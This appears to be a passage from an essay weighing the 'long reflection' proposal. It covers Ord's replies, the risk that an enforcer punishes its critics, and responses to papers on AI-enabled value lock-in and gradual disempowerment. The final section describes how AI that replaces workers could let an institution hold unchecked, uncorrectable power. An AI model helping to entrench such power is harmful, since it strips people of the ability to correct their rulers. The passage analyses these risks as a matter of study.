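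Ord's 2026 comments answer part of this. He describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years, so he can agree that open societies are already reflecting. He adds that nobody should cut the process off by taking a radical step too early. He would also let most growth continue, but a ban on settling space would eventually limit it, because 3% growth could not go on for many centuries on one planet.

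A ban is not necessarily illiberal, since democracies already forbid people to own nuclear weapons. But every policy in a democracy is provisional, as Goldstein and Salib say, so a delay that any new majority could cancel might not last a decade. Ord's book suggests a compromise that would allow people to make an irreversible choice only after a delay or with a large supermajority. This resembles a constitution more than a ruler. It would still need an enforcer, but the enforcer would answer to voters and courts, so a critic would depend less on its goodwill.

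*For A Deep Reflection* defends the proposal differently, arguing that private actors should not transform the universe through unplanned decisions and that a ruthless race for resources could waste most of what the future might contain. It adds that the reflection need not take long, because with AI's help people might make more progress in a few years than they otherwise would in a thousand. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as only one possible way for society to guide itself towards a very good future.

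A short reflection would avoid several of the problems with an enforcer. A single leader could see it through, and even the impatient ruler with r and p at 5% would lose only about two fifths of the postponed income's value by waiting five years. But it would require AI that is very good at philosophy, and Ord intended the reflection to come before superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib see a further problem if the AI reaches conclusions that most people reject. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, and argument alone might convince hardly anyone.

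Critics and defenders also disagree about whether people can safely postpone moral questions until an enforcer is in place. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suspects that moral philosophy has to develop within ordinary life. Dai thinks humanity will be secure only after it has largely corrected its own flaws, because until then it may lead itself into a trap or end its reflection too early out of overconfidence. Ord replied that people should deal with urgent dangers first, and that he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. His expectation is plausible while people can speak freely, but if the trap is an enforcer that punishes its critics, people may notice it and be afraid to say so.

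### Rulers who no longer need workers

Goldstein and Salib also respond to two papers about how advanced AI could change a ruler's position. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do almost any work people can would make it easier to preserve values over time. An institution with plenty of such AI and uncontested military and economic dominance could keep its values indefinitely, without having to worry about tolerant leaders dying or soldiers changing their minds. This would help a long reflection if the institution were really committed to free inquiry, but if it weren't, nobody could correct its values.

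Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has had such dominance, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder for one to arise. They also doubt that the many groups in an open society would agree to create one. The same doubt applies to a powerful enforcer, since anyone who expects to disagree with it has a reason to oppose creating it.

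In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, will have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. This threatens the basis of Olson's argument, because a ruler would no longer need healthy and productive subjects for tax revenue.

Goldstein and Salib answer that this reasoning comes from research on states that live on income from outside their own economies, such as the oil states of the Gulf. If citizens owned the AI, they could refuse to pay taxes on it, much as workers can strike. Voters could also remove a government that ignored them, and Goldstein and Salib note that Norway's government remains responsive despite its oil.

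The evidence on oil and media freedom supports them only for mature democracies. An unelected enforcer would be more like the rulers of less democratic countries, and a tax strike would hardly threaten it if it could seize the machines.
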